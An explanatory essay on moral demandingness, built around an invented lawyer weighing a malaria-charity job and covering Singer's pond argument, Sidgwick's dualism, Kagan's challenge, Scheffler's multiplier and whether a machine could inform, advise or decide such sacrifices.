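# The greatest good and personal cost: who should draw the line, and whether AI can

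## What does it mean to weigh the greatest good against personal cost?

People can often do more good for others by giving up something of their own, such as money, time, health or a career. On most moral views, people ought to make some of these sacrifices but may stop at some point. Moral philosophers discuss where that point lies in debates about demandingness. A related question is who may set it for somebody else. Because people can now ask an AI system about such choices, or let it make them, the question also arises of whether AI can draw the line.

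In an invented case, Ruth is a 38-year-old tax lawyer, well paid and good at her work. A malaria charity asks her to run its supply chain abroad for ten years. The job pays a quarter of her present salary, she would probably fall ill more than once, and she would have to leave the choir she founded. The charity's other candidate is much weaker, and everyone involved agrees that Ruth would save about two hundred more lives. Would it be good of her to go, and would it be wrong of her to stay?

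Many people would say it would be very good of her to go but not wrong to stay. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can defend both judgments together.

Counting the good impartially means giving Ruth's good exactly the same weight as anyone else's. If she loses an amount *c* by going and other people together gain an amount *b*, her going makes the outcome better whenever *b* is even slightly larger than *c*. Views differ on what *b* and *c* measure (happiness, satisfied desires or a longer list of goods), but the choice hardly matters when comparing two hundred lives with a salary and a choir. It matters more that *b* covers only the difference Ruth makes. If the other candidate had been nearly as able, most of the two hundred would live anyway, and *b* would shrink to a handful of lives. Sacrifice has no value of its own in this count, so if Ruth could save three hundred people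 by staying a lawyer and giving most of her salary away, staying would be the better choice.

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, with the good counted in this way. A consequentialist therefore holds that going is best and staying is wrong. Taking the new job would not end Ruth's obligations, either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, spending an evening watching television is wrong if the viewer could do more good at a food bank, and volunteering at the food bank is wrong if she could do still more by delivering medical aid in Africa. A donor must keep giving as long as the recipients gain more than she loses, possibly until she is as badly off as they are.

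The demandingness objection holds that a moral theory with such results is mistaken because it requires too much. It applies to some theories other than consequentialism too. In 1930, W. D. Ross recognised separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but held that a person must do as much good as she can when no such duty conflicts. Unless Ruth has promised somebody to stay, his view would also require her to go abroad.

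Cost, in this debate, means whatever the person who makes the sacrifice (the cost-bearer) would lose or forgo. The income Ruth would lose is a cost, and so are her fevers; in a war zone, the risk to her life would outweigh both. Giving up the choir is also a cost, because people build their lives around such projects. Freedom is harder to classify. Suppose the charity matched her salary and let her work from home, and her moving would do only a little more good than her staying. She would lose nothing in the ordinary sense. Seana Shiffrin and Theron Pummer have argued that a person in that position may still decline, because the main course of her life is hers to decide.

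Asking whether Ruth *must* go is asking whether morality requires it. Morality requires an act when it would be wrong not to do it. Most people accept that it requires some sacrifices, such as ruining one's clothes to pull a drowning child from a pond, the example Peter Singer used to argue for far larger ones. An act is permitted when doing it is not wrong. Some permitted acts are optional and morally indifferent, like ordering tea instead of coffee. Others are supererogatory, meaning good but not required.

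"Supererogation" comes from the Latin for paying out more than is due. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on supererogation, the idea developed in Roman Catholic thought, Lutherans and Calvinists attacked it fiercely, and secular philosophers took it up only in 1958, when J. O. Urmson published "Saints and Heroes". The Encyclopedia of Heroism Studies gives the argument for such a category: a heroic act can go beyond what morality requires, yet it is plainly not wrong, and it cannot be morally indifferent because people admire it. Supererogatory acts typically involve great cost, but they don't have to. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Supererogation* (2013) lists heroic self-sacrifice and extremely generous charity, but sometimes also forgiveness and minor favours.

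If Ruth's going would be supererogatory, she would deserve admiration for going but no blame for staying. A strict consequentialist must reject this, because on that view anything short of the best is wrong. Someone who wants to allow for supererogatory acts can say that Ruth has a prerogative, a permission to give her own good more weight than an impartial count would.

### Selfishness, self-interest and other people's sacrifices

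Ruth's self-interest is whatever makes her own life go well, whereas selfishness is a preoccupation with oneself so strong that one hardly notices other people's pleasures and pains. Henry Sidgwick, the Cambridge philosopher whose *The Methods of Ethics* first appeared in 1874, thought selfishness was bad for the selfish. He wrote that there was "no imprudence more flagrant", in a passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004). Most people get much of their happiness from sympathy with others, so a person who saw her own interest clearly would cultivate more sympathy than people usually do.

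Ruth's loss may therefore be smaller than her pay cut suggests, because she might find the charity's work more satisfying than tax law. It may also be larger, if going means leaving an elderly father. Sympathy does not always make up for what a person gives up. Sidgwick's example was the soldier who gives up his life in battle and so can have no later satisfaction to make up for it. A person can recognize that doing the most good would leave them worse off, and decline to do it, without being selfish.

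Talk of "the greater good" also tends to hide who bears the loss. When Ruth gives up her salary, she bears the loss she chooses. Suppose instead that she treats the two hundred with drugs she has taken from a hospital, and that forty patients there die as a result. Now other people bear the loss she chooses. In an impartial count, both cases look like a smaller loss for a larger gain. Critics of consequentialism therefore object that it demands too much of the person acting, who must die if her death will save two others. They also object that it permits her to do too much to other people, since it allows and even requires her to kill one innocent person to save two.

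A well-known example combines these charges. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with strong moral objections to chemical and biological weapons, who is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more eager chemist will take it and the work will go faster. Williams thought it absurd to require George to accept, and the case became an influential statement of the demandingness objection. But George surely thinks that helping to make such weapons would be wrong, not merely that he *may* refuse, so his complaint is at least as much about what consequentialism permits as about what it demands.

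David Sobel has doubted that the charge of demanding too much is separate from the charge of permitting too much. If Ruth stays, two hundred people die, which is a far greater loss than hers. Sobel asks why making her go is demanding on her, while letting her stay is not demanding on them. In his view, anyone who counts only her loss is already treating what a person brings about as more important than what she merely allows, and the same thought lies behind the ban on killing one person to save two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a duty not to kill even to save one's own life is demanding, although it requires only that a person allow her own death. The duty is demanding because it falls on her and she loses something by complying. Ross's theory is also open to the charge of demanding too much, but not to the charge of permitting too much. These points seem enough to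 show that the charges are distinct. They do less to explain why Ruth's loss should get special treatment, and a defender of prerogatives still has to explain that.

A prerogative to protect one's own interests also needs a separate duty not to harm others. Suppose Ruth may save her own life rather than die for two strangers, and killing is no worse than letting die. Then she may kill two strangers to save herself, which not even a consequentialist would allow. Shelly Kagan and others have used this argument against theories that include the prerogative without the duty.

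### Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason

Sidgwick wanted to know what it would be *reasonable* for someone like Ruth to do, a deeper question than what morality requires of her. He compared three methods by which people decide how to act: pursuing their own happiness (egoism), following the rules of common-sense morality, and pursuing everyone's happiness (utilitarianism, the kind of consequentialism on which happiness is the good). He thought that common-sense rules about truth and justice, when examined closely, depend on utilitarian reasoning, so he could reconcile those two methods, but he could not reconcile egoism with them.

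His case for impartiality starts from a claim he took to be self-evident, that no individual's good matters more than any other's from "the point of view of the Universe", unless more good is likely to be achieved in one case than in the other. He added that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally, not just at one part of it. He concluded that each person should regard another's good as much as her own, except where it is smaller or where she can know or achieve it with less certainty.

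If an egoist claims that his happiness is part of the good of the universe, a utilitarian can answer that other people's happiness is good in just the same way. But Sidgwick conceded in *The Methods of Ethics* that the egoist can instead claim only that his happiness is the ultimate end *for him*. Sidgwick thought the distinction between one individual and another was "real and fundamental", and that a person is concerned with the quality of his own existence in a way that he isn't with anyone else's. He did not see how anyone could prove that this distinction should not decide what it is rational for a person to pursue. The only rational way left to persuade the egoist is to show him that serving others will make him happier.

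This problem isn't limited to egoists, since a person may accept the principle of benevolence and still think it irrational to sacrifice her own happiness to anything else. Sidgwick believed that this was on the whole the common-sense view, and he said he held it himself. In an 1889 essay, he described two convictions that seemed equally clear to him. The first was that he ought to give up his own happiness if others would gain more than he lost, and the second was that it would be irrational to give up any of it without equal compensation at some time. In Ruth's case, these convictions conflict whenever her net loss *c* is above zero and the gain to others *b* is greater than *c*.

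Philosophers call this conflict the dualism of practical reason. *The Dualism of the Practical Reason* (2008) separates two difficulties in it. The first is that someone facing the conflict cannot learn from reason what she ought to do all things considered. The second is that the two principles cannot both be self-evident, however evident they look, because they conflict. In everyday thinking, people tend to hide the problem. Sidgwick observed that common-sense morality includes the assumption that virtue always serves a person's true interest. Yet people who share that assumption praise someone who meets certain death to save another. A just God who rewarded virtue would remove the conflict. Sidgwick spent years on psychical research, partly hoping to find evidence of life after death that would support morality, but he never got the proof he wanted. He ended the first edition of his book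 by declaring that the "Cosmos" of duty had been reduced to chaos.

G. E. Moore, Sidgwick's former student, thought the whole problem was a confusion. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argued that a God who rewarded people for doing their duty would change the facts without removing the contradiction. If one man's happiness is the sole good, then everybody's happiness cannot also be the sole good, even if the same conduct secures both. For Moore, the only rational question is how to choose between my own good and that of others, and the answer rests on the same principle as a choice between two other people. That is a good argument against an egoist who thinks his happiness is the sole good. But Sidgwick's egoist makes the narrower claim that his happiness is the ultimate end for him, and J. L. Mackie later objected that Moore had begged the question.

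Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use evolution to argue for impartial benevolence over egoism. Natural selection would favour creatures that put themselves and their kin first whether or not they had good reason to, so they consider the pull of egoism poor evidence for it. They argue that impartial benevolence has no such explanation, and that people may grasp it through the same general capacity to reason that lets them do advanced mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is an open question whether benevolence also has an evolutionary explanation. Skelton's *Sidgwick's Ethics* (2025) evaluates Sidgwick's argument for the dualism a century and a half after he made it.

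Derek Parfit accepted the conflict but did not despair over it. He thought that people can compare the strength of personal and impartial reasons, and that when one act would be impartially better and another would be better for the agent or those close to her, she often has sufficient reason to do either. Kurt Baier made the related point that a reason can make an act reasonable without making it unreasonable to do anything else. On this reading, Ruth's attachment to her own life justifies her staying but leaves her equally free to go, without contradiction. This fits what many people would say about her. The weakness in Parfit's view is that "often" leaves open how large *b* must become before staying stops being reasonable. Some philosophers answer with a multiplier, which is how many times more a person may count her own good than a stranger's.

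### Three questions, and what a machine might do

The first question is where the line lies between the sacrifices morality requires and those it leaves up to the person. The second is who may set that line for Ruth: Ruth herself, the people who would live, her community, or an expert. The third is whether a machine could find the line or set it.

Knowing the answer does not give someone the right to impose it. Ruth's sister may be right that Ruth ought to go, but she isn't entitled to send in Ruth's resignation. A surgeon who knows how much good a kidney would do must not take one from an unwilling donor. Someone can also have the right to decide and still decide badly. People owe the tax a legislature sets even if the rate is foolish, and the legislature has to choose some rate even if morality doesn't determine an exact one.

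What a machine needs to be useful depends on its job. A machine that *informs* gives Ruth estimates of, for example, the lives at stake, her lost pension and her risk of malaria, and leaves the weighing to her. For that it needs to be accurate. A machine that *advises* tells her that she ought to go or that she may stay, which is a moral judgement, though she can reject it. A machine *decides* when its verdict takes effect without her agreement, as it would if a government conscripted lawyers for relief work and let software pick them. And a machine may *act on a rule that others wrote*, like a payroll program that takes ten per cent of every salary for foreign aid because a legislature passed a levy. In that case the legislators did the weighing when they settled on ten per cent, and the program only calculates the deduction.

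These roles overlap. If a program gives each of Ruth's options a single score, the score depends on somebody's view of how many years without a choir equal a life, even if the program's makers present it as information. Advice that Ruth always follows is, in practice, a decision. A rule as loose as "take what each person can fairly spare" leaves nearly all of the decision to whatever applies it.

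So the questions about machines can have different answers. A system might judge sacrifices better than any human and still have no right to decide Ruth's. The payroll program judges nothing, but the legislature gives it legal authority to make its deduction. Ruth can sacrifice herself, but a machine with nothing of its own to lose can only impose sacrifices on others. The objections to sacrificing other people therefore apply to its decisions, even when Ruth would be heroic to make the same choice.

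## Is there a limit to what morality can require of a person?

Most people think Ruth may stay at her law firm. Peter Singer made the best-known argument that people in her position owe far more than they suppose. He wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in November 1971, when nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food, shelter and medical care. The essay later inspired the founders of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. The organization's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* reprints it with a postscript. Singer reported that keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost about £464 million, and that all donors together had given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, while its share of the cost of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, had already passed £275 million.

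### Singer's argument

Singer gave the argument in a stronger and a weaker version. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in their *Study Guide* to the essay, set out the weaker one in steps that run roughly as follows:

1. It is very bad when people suffer or die for want of food, shelter or medical care.
2. People in rich countries can prevent some of this by giving to effective charities instead of buying things for themselves.
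3. Many of the things they buy have no moral significance.
4. Anyone who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant ought to do so.
5. So people ought to give to effective charities rather than buy those things.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a person can accept all four without being a utilitarian. Most of the dispute is about premise 4. Singer supported it with the example of a passer-by who can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond but would muddy their clothes doing so. Nearly everyone thinks the passer-by must wade in, and premise 4 would explain why.

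The stronger version of Singer's principle requires a person to prevent something bad unless she would have to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. Such a sacrifice could mean causing something comparably bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to bring about a comparable good. She would have to keep giving until a further gift caused her and her dependants as much suffering as it relieved. In 1971, that meant living almost like a Bengali refugee. Singer believed this version was correct, but he offered the weaker one because he thought nobody could deny it and because it would still transform life in rich countries.

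Ruth may stay under the weaker version, because ten years of her life, her health and her choir are morally significant. The stronger version requires her to go, because they are not comparable in importance to two hundred lives. Under both versions, she would have to stop spending much of her salary on things that matter little to her.

The pond case supports only the weaker version. Thomas Hurka, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral demands, points out that an argument for the stronger version would need a different starting case. For example, the passer-by might have to lose both legs to save the child, or die to save two children. People do not agree that she must make either sacrifice.

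The weaker version has its own problem: someone must decide what counts as morally significant, and Singer left that to his readers. John Arthur replied that a person could think fashionable clothes significant without being obviously irrational, and Singer conceded in the postscript that the weaker principle makes the duty too easy to avoid. He still thought most people would admit that they spend considerable sums on things that are insignificant by their own standards. Chappell and Meissner suggest using the pond as a check. Someone who considers designer clothes part of her identity may change her mind when she asks whether she would let a child drown to keep them.

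If Singer is right, it is wrong not to give to famine relief, so giving is not supererogatory. He considered a worry he found in Sidgwick and Urmson, that a very demanding moral code would lead people to ignore morality altogether, including its ban on murder. Singer thought this unlikely because what people are willing to do depends heavily on what others around them do and expect. Giving away half one's income sounds absurd where people consider five per cent generous. He added that the worry concerns only what people should require of one another, so it does not show that any individual may give less.

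### Is a charity appeal like the pond?

A critic can accept that the passer-by must save the child but deny that a donor must save a famine victim, because the child is close by and the victim may be thousands of miles away. Singer replied that distance used to matter because people knew little about what strangers abroad needed, but relief workers can now direct the help. Chappell and Meissner vary the case so that the pond is in another country and the passer-by can save the child by paying some money and pressing a button. It seems she must still do this. Frances Kamm has defended the view that distance weakens the duty, but the button case suggests that it cannot weaken it much.

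Another difference is that millions of people could give to famine relief. Singer thought it obvious that the passer-by would have no less of a duty if other adults stood around the pond doing nothing. He gave more attention to the more plausible-sounding argument that he need give only £5, because the refugees would have enough if everybody in his circumstances gave that much, and he has no reason to give more than others like him. Singer replied that this conclusion holds only if everybody does give £5. Since most people will not, a larger gift from him prevents more suffering. Chappell and Meissner grant that it is unfair when one person has to make up for others who refuse, but argue that letting the child drown is more unfair still.

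A donor also never learns whom she saved, whereas the passer-by can see the child. Chappell and Meissner think seeing someone in need affects how much blame a person deserves for not helping. A person who watches a child drown must care very little about others, while an ordinary, fairly kind person can easily forget about distant poverty. On their account, failing to give may be just as serious a mistake as walking past the pond, though less blameworthy. This would explain why the two failures feel different, but it doesn't prove they are equally wrong.

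Emergencies raise another problem for Singer's argument. Suppose a woman is carrying a donation that will save two lives if she delivers it at once, and on her way she passes the drowning child. If rescuing the child were just one way of doing good, she should walk on, since two lives are more than one. But many people think she should stop. Fiona Woollard and others infer that there is a separate duty of rescue, stronger than the general duty to do good. If they are right, the duty to save the child in the pond supports only a weaker duty to give to charity. The woman loses nothing herself either way, so personal cost cannot explain the difference between the two duties. However, the child is also near and visible, and a defender of Singer could reply that walking on would look callous without being wrong.

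It is also hard to explain why an emergency death should matter more than any other preventable death. Aksel Sterri and Ole Martin Moen compare the duty of rescue to informal insurance, in which everyone agrees to help in rare disasters because anyone might need help. Chappell and Meissner object that a passer-by must also rescue infants and severely disabled people, who could not return the favour. They add that the insurance account gives the wrong reason for saving a child. If robots that avoid water agreed to free people from railway tracks in return for people fetching the robots' paper clips out of puddles, then on the insurance account the duty to fetch a paper clip would be the same kind of duty as the duty to save a child.

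A person who saves one child from a pond can usually go home, but a donor who saves one life can always save another. Chappell and Meissner accept that someone facing an endless row of ponds may sometimes take a break. They therefore apply the weaker principle to a person's giving as a whole, so that many trivial sacrifices can add up to a significant one. This leaves people a good deal of time and money for their own projects, but still requires much more than almost anyone gives.

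### The demandingness objection

Critics of consequentialism argue in the opposite direction, from a sacrifice that seems too great to the falsity of the theory behind it:

1. If consequentialism is true, a person must give up her life whenever doing so would save two strangers.
2. Morality does not require this.
3. So consequentialism is false.

The argument is valid, so a consequentialist who wants to answer it has to reject one of the premises. Critics can also make the argument with smaller sacrifices.

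Some try to weaken premise 1 by arguing that the theory requires less than it seems to. They point out that people who never rest burn out and do less good, and that people know more about what helps their own families than about what helps strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that nobody needs special knowledge to see that two lives are worth more than one, or that $1,000 will do more for starving people than for a well-off family. *The Demandingness Objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023) suggests instead that utilitarians need not blame everyone who does less than the best, because constant blame would discourage people from trying. Withholding blame makes the theory easier to live with, but it does not concede the critic's claim that a person who keeps her life does nothing wrong.

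Singer rejects premise 2 because he sees no reason why a demanding conclusion should count against his view rather than against people's ordinary standards. MacAskill and colleagues add that many philosophers think morality can require people to risk their property and lives in wartime, and they argue that extreme poverty makes the stakes just as high today.

A defender of premise 2 has to say what makes the sacrifice too great. One answer is that some losses are more than morality can ever require. York (2024) argues in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness* that this cannot be right. He imagines a village where people take turns keeping watch at night and agree that the guard will blow a horn if attackers come, although the noise will draw the attackers to her. When they come, she must blow it even if she will die, and even if they come every few nights. Her agreement surely explains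 much of this duty. But if an agreement can make it her duty to risk death, there is no fixed limit to what morality can require a person to lose. What counts as too much depends on the reasons for the sacrifice, and the critic must show that saving two strangers is not reason enough.

Bernard Williams's case of George, the chemist offered a weapons job, was an early attempt to show why a sacrifice can be unreasonable. Williams argued that consequentialism makes George treat the commitments that define him as no more important than anyone else's projects, and abandon them whenever doing so would produce more good. He called this an attack on George's integrity. Hurka thinks the example mixes two objections, because George believes the work itself is wrong. A clearer example would involve an act that is plainly permissible and perhaps heroic. Hurka also finds the emphasis on identity unnecessary,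 since a morality that merely forbade people to relax would also seem too demanding. Ruth's case avoids both problems, because running a malaria charity is admirable and much of what she would lose is ordinary money and comfort.

The examples people choose also make appeals to integrity more persuasive. Sobel, in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, observed that these appeals are persuasive only when a person's project requires her to leave others without help. If her deepest project required her to injure people, few would think her integrity permitted it.

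### Kagan's challenge

Many philosophers treat premise 2 as too obvious to need a defence. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), called this "intuition mongering". He asked for an explanation of the whole ordinary view, which holds that people may sometimes decline to do what is best, must do it at other times, and deserve praise when they make a sacrifice they could have declined. He reviewed three attempted explanations and thought they all failed.

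David Heyd proposed that reasons to help others and reasons to pursue one's own ends cannot be compared in strength. That would explain why Ruth may either go or stay. Kagan objected that this view would also let people withhold help that requires almost no sacrifice, so the passer-by could leave the child in the pond to keep her clothes clean. Heyd also suggested that morality contains only the rules a society needs to survive. But a society could survive even if nobody ever rescued a stranger, and rescuing a stranger is surely a duty when it requires no sacrifice.

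Thomas Nagel's account has the reverse problem. He argued that some reasons apply to everyone and others only to the person whose project is at stake. Everyone has a reason to want Nagel's headache to stop, but few others have a reason to care whether he becomes a first-rate pianist. If Ruth's personal reasons outweigh her reasons to help, she may stay. But then going would mean acting against her stronger reasons, and Kagan could not see how Nagel would explain why she is still free to go.

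Later work suggests that Kagan was too pessimistic in doubting that any account of reasons could avoid both problems. Joshua Gert, much like Baier, holds that some reasons justify an act without requiring it, so Ruth may either stay or go. In the pond case, keeping a shirt clean is too weak a reason to justify failing to rescue the child.

This shows that the ordinary view can be coherent, but not that it is true. Kagan would still ask why a person's own losses should matter so much. He concluded that if nobody can defend the intuition, it may be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he may be wrong to assume that a limit needs further justification. This objection has some force, since people also accept the duty to save the drowning child before they hear a theory of it. If that unexplained judgment can support Singer's argument, it is not clear why one about dying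 for two strangers should count for nothing.

### What might justify a limit

Samuel Scheffler, the third philosopher Kagan reviewed, made the most systematic attempt. He began from the fact that people give their own projects far more weight than those projects have in an impartial count. He argued that a morality fit for persons should take account of this. A consequentialist can do so by counting the special pain of giving up a project as part of the outcome. But morality can also do so by giving people a prerogative, which means they need not always do what is best. Scheffler claimed only that this second response is reasonable, not that every sound morality must include it.

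Kagan replied that people's tendency to favour themselves is no reason to let them do so. If it were, an egoist could use it to justify favouring himself without limit. Kagan's argument that a prerogative needs a separate duty not to harm also applies to Scheffler, who rejected such duties. Most people think they need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. A multiplier large enough to let them refuse would also let a man kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Kagan suggested two ways to repair Scheffler's argument: claim that moral requirements must be able to motivate people, or that close relationships need some protection from impartial demands. He was not sure that either would work.

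Woollard appeals instead to people's authority over what is theirs. If Ruth had to hand over her body, time and money whenever someone else would gain slightly more from them, they would be no more hers than anyone else's. This explains both halves of the common judgment about her, since what belongs to a person is hers to keep or give away. It also helps explain why Sally may not take Joe's kidney in Sobel's example, described below. Yet a person can have a duty to give up what is hers, as the passer-by must give up her clean clothes. Ownership may therefore show that morality lets people keep something, but not how much.

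Michael Slote and Seana Shiffrin hold that people need moral autonomy, meaning a wide choice among permissible acts. Under consequentialism, Ruth has only one permissible option, except in the rare case where two tie for best. Their argument defends her freedom to choose a career even when the alternative would require no sacrifice from her. A consequentialist could answer that if this freedom is good for people, it should be weighed against other goods, and other people's lives may outweigh it. Slote and Shiffrin's defence therefore works only if people are entitled to this freedom even when other goods outweigh it.

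For Kamm, the permission reflects each person's status as an end in herself. If Ruth always had to do what produced the most good, she would matter only as a means to it. A consequentialist can reply that Ruth's happiness counts in the total as much as anybody's, so she isn't merely a means. Kamm seems to think that having one's happiness counted matters less than having a life of one's own to lead. Readers who already think there is a limit will probably find that convincing. Hurka reports Kagan's suspicion that such arguments restate the permission in grander language without giving an independent reason for it.

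Garrett Cullity tried to show that morality without such permissions is self-contradictory. Suppose it is wrong for Ruth to spend $1,000 on her own pleasures. If she gives the money away, the recipients will spend some of it on their own pleasures. That must be wrong too, and she cannot have a duty to help others do wrong. Richard Arneson answered that a pleasure can be good for someone even when she was wrong to pursue it. The recipients are poorer, so they gain more from the money than Ruth would, and the outcome is better if she gives it. His answer seems right, so the case for a limit depends on the other defences.

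### Joe, Sally and the kidney

Sobel supports his doubt about the demandingness objection, mentioned earlier in Ruth's case, with an example. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent though reduced life with one, and Sally will die without one of them. Critics say that requiring Joe to donate, as consequentialism does, is too demanding. But if morality lets him refuse, Sally dies, and she loses more than he would have by donating.

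A critic who counts only Joe's loss has already rejected consequentialism, so Sobel concludes that the objection cannot be the reason for rejecting it. He argues that the critic needs a separate argument for giving Joe's loss special weight, but he does not claim that Joe must donate.

Sobel tested other ways of stating the objection. One is that consequentialism demands too much over a lifetime, or never gives people a break from its demands. But famine and disease can also ruin a whole life, and they don't give people a break either. Another is that morality should make the largest burden on any one person as small as possible. In that case Joe must donate, because Sally's burden is larger than his. In each version, Joe is excused from donating only if his loss is given extra weight because he is the one who has to act.

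Hurka accepts that last point and does not see it as a problem, because he thinks a duty is demanding only on the person who has it. Counting the losses of everyone she might help as well would lead back to something close to consequentialism.

Sobel anticipated this kind of reply. He wrote that people may use "demanding" only for costs that a theory requires, but then a theory can be more demanding than its rival and still cost everyone less overall, so somebody has to explain why its demands should worry us. Hurka explains well what the objection means, but Sobel seems right that this does not give it force. The force has to come from ideas like Woollard's or Kamm's about what it is for a life to belong to the person living it. If one of those ideas succeeds, Joe is allowed to refuse, and the objection would be a way of stating that conclusion rather than the argument for it.

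### Egoism and the denial of any duty to aid

Ethical egoism, the view that a person ought always to do whatever is best for herself, is the opposite extreme from Singer's position. It is more defensible than its reputation suggests. Sidgwick could not refute it, and an egoist who thinks ahead will keep promises, help neighbours and join schemes of mutual rescue, because she will need other people's help too. She can also explain why Ruth's loss matters so much to Ruth without introducing a multiplier.

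But egoism conflicts with what most people think about Ruth, because it implies that going abroad would be wrong if it left her worse off on balance, however many people she would save. It leaves her as little freedom as consequentialism does, since each view requires whichever act is best by its own measure. Egoism also gives the passer-by no reason to save a child who can do nothing for her in return, unless she would enjoy doing it or suffer for refusing. And if she could safely profit from harming someone, egoism would require her to do it.

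Jan Narveson, by contrast, denied in his 2003 article "We Don't Owe Them a Thing!" that people have any duty to help the distant poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a radical version of this view, on which people have duties not to harm or interfere with others but no duty to benefit them, even when helping requires no sacrifice. On this version, Ruth may go abroad, and others may admire her for it. The view is simple, and because it includes no duties to help, it avoids Kagan's puzzle about why such duties should stop at one point and not another. It also meets Sobel's challenge openly, since it makes the difference between harming people and failing to help them the foundation of morality.

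A morality that only forbids harm can still require a great deal. Sally must die rather than take Joe's kidney, which MacAskill and colleagues cite as proof that ordinary morality, too, is sometimes very demanding. The pond case is harder to handle, because the passer-by did not push the child in, and the child would be no better off if she had never come along. Chappell and Meissner point out that, on this view, she could sit down and eat popcorn while the child drowned. A defender can call her heartless while insisting that she violated no duty. Most people will find that too weak, and their reaction is about as firm as any in the debate.

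### What each side must accept

The positions give these verdicts on four cases:

| Position | Ruin one's clothes to save a child | Leave one's career to save two hundred people | Die to save two strangers | Take Joe's kidney to save oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Must | Must | Must | Must, if the outcome is better overall |
| A limited prerogative with a duty not to harm | Must | Depends on the limit | May | Must not |
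| No duty to aid | May | May | May | Must not |
| Ethical egoism | Only if it pays | Must not, if one loses by it | Must not, if one loses by it | Must, if it pays |

Consequentialists must accept the last two verdicts in their row. They can argue that stealing organs would frighten people and so rarely improve the outcome, but they cannot say that Joe has a right to his kidney regardless of the outcome. They must also hold that a person who declines to die to save two strangers acts wrongly, even if they don't blame her.

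Someone who defends a limited prerogative must tell Sally that Joe does not wrong her by letting her die, even though she loses far more than he would by helping. This defence depends on a claim about Joe's special standing in his own life, which may be harder to prove than the conclusion that he does not wrong her. The limit also excuses less than its defender might expect. It may excuse Ruth from spending ten years abroad, but not from giving up purchases she would hardly miss, which is all that the weaker version of Singer's argument requires.

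## Can the limit be stated as a rule or a number?

Most people think that Ruth may keep her career but that the passer-by may not keep her clothes clean, so they place the limit somewhere between the two. Ruth might not need to know exactly where, because she has one choice to make and can talk it over with friends. A machine that decided for her and thousands of people like her would need somebody to write it a rule or supply many example verdicts from which it could learn one.

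Philosophers have proposed several rules, which Thomas Hurka sorts into two groups in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Rules in the first group weaken the duty to do good, mostly regardless of what a person would lose by fulfilling it. Those in the second don't weaken the duty but let the person's losses count against it.

### Requiring less good

Michael Slote proposed a *satisficing* duty, which requires only that an outcome be good enough. That could mean that everyone has a reasonably good life, or that a person has done a reasonable share, say two thirds, of the good she could have done. Both readings excuse too much in some cases. Under the first, if everyone already lives fairly well, a person need not press a button that would make their lives better, even though pressing it takes no effort. Under the second, a person with two buttons may press the one that does two thirds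 as much good as the other, even if she has no reason to choose it.

The same rule can also require far too much. Suppose the most a woman could do is save six strangers by giving up her life. Under a two-thirds rule she may stop at four, but she must still die to save those four. If the share is lowered to a half, she must still die to save three. Ruth would have to go abroad unless she had some other way of saving at least 134 people. The rule is too lenient in some cases and too harsh in others because it ignores what the person herself would lose.

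Immanuel Kant's idea of an imperfect duty is looser. It requires a person to make other people's good one of her aims, but leaves her some latitude about when and how much to help. She can do nothing today if she does a reasonable amount over the years. This may describe how many decent people already live, but a machine could not apply it unless somebody specified how much is reasonable. Latitude about timing also does not help her if even a reasonable amount would ruin her. Some defenders of the idea add that a person who refuses to help when she would lose almost nothing has not really adopted the aim. That seems right, but that judgment depends on how much she would lose.

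Liam Murphy's proposal does produce a number, because it requires each person to do only as much as she would have to do if everyone else did their part. Suppose ending extreme poverty took $300 billion a year and a billion people could afford to pay equal shares. Each would owe $300. Murphy was more concerned with fairness than with sacrifice, and he thought a person's duty should not grow because other people neglect theirs. But suppose two people can save a third for $20 in total, and one of them refuses to pay his $10. On Murphy's view, the other has no duty to pay the extra $10, even if the third person will die without it. The view also sets no limit on sacrifice when nobody else can help. A lone bystander who could save two drowning people only by dying herself would have to do so, because her share is the whole rescue.

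Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism deals better with the lone bystander. Hooker holds that an act is right if it follows the moral rules that would have the best consequences if a large majority of a society, say 90 per cent, internalised them. Few people would obey a rule requiring them to die whenever their death would save two strangers, and teaching it to a whole society would take vast resources, so the best set of rules probably leaves it out.

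It is harder to tell how much charity the best rules would require. Hurka asks whether a demanding rule that people obeyed 30 per cent of the time might do more good than an easier one they obeyed 80 per cent of the time. It could, because if the demanding rule required people to give away half their income and the easier one a tenth, the demanding rule would raise 15 per cent of all income and the easier one 8 per cent. Hooker's test might then favour a rule that most people would call excessive.

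The 90 per cent figure is a problem too. Rules that suit a society where nearly everyone accepts them may require too little of someone who lives where hardly anyone does, and a different percentage might make different rules best. It is also odd for Ruth's obligations this year to depend on what would happen if almost everybody had learned a code that nobody has taught them.

### The multiplier

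Scheffler's proposal puts the person's own loss directly into the calculation by means of a multiplier, *M*, which might be as high as ten. With *c* again for her loss and *b* for other people's gain, she must make the sacrifice when

*b* > *M* × *c*

and may decline it otherwise. With *M* = 10 and a loss of 2, the threshold is 20. If others would gain 15, she may refuse, although refusing makes the outcome worse by 13. If they would gain 25, she must accept the loss.

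Setting *M* at 1 gives consequentialism again, and a higher *M* gives a more lenient morality. The formula handles the cases that caused trouble for the weaker duties. When helping takes nothing from her, *M* × *c* is zero, so she must press the button. She must pay the full $20 to save a life even if the other person won't contribute. She may decline to die for four strangers, because four lives are fewer than ten, but she would have to die for eleven.

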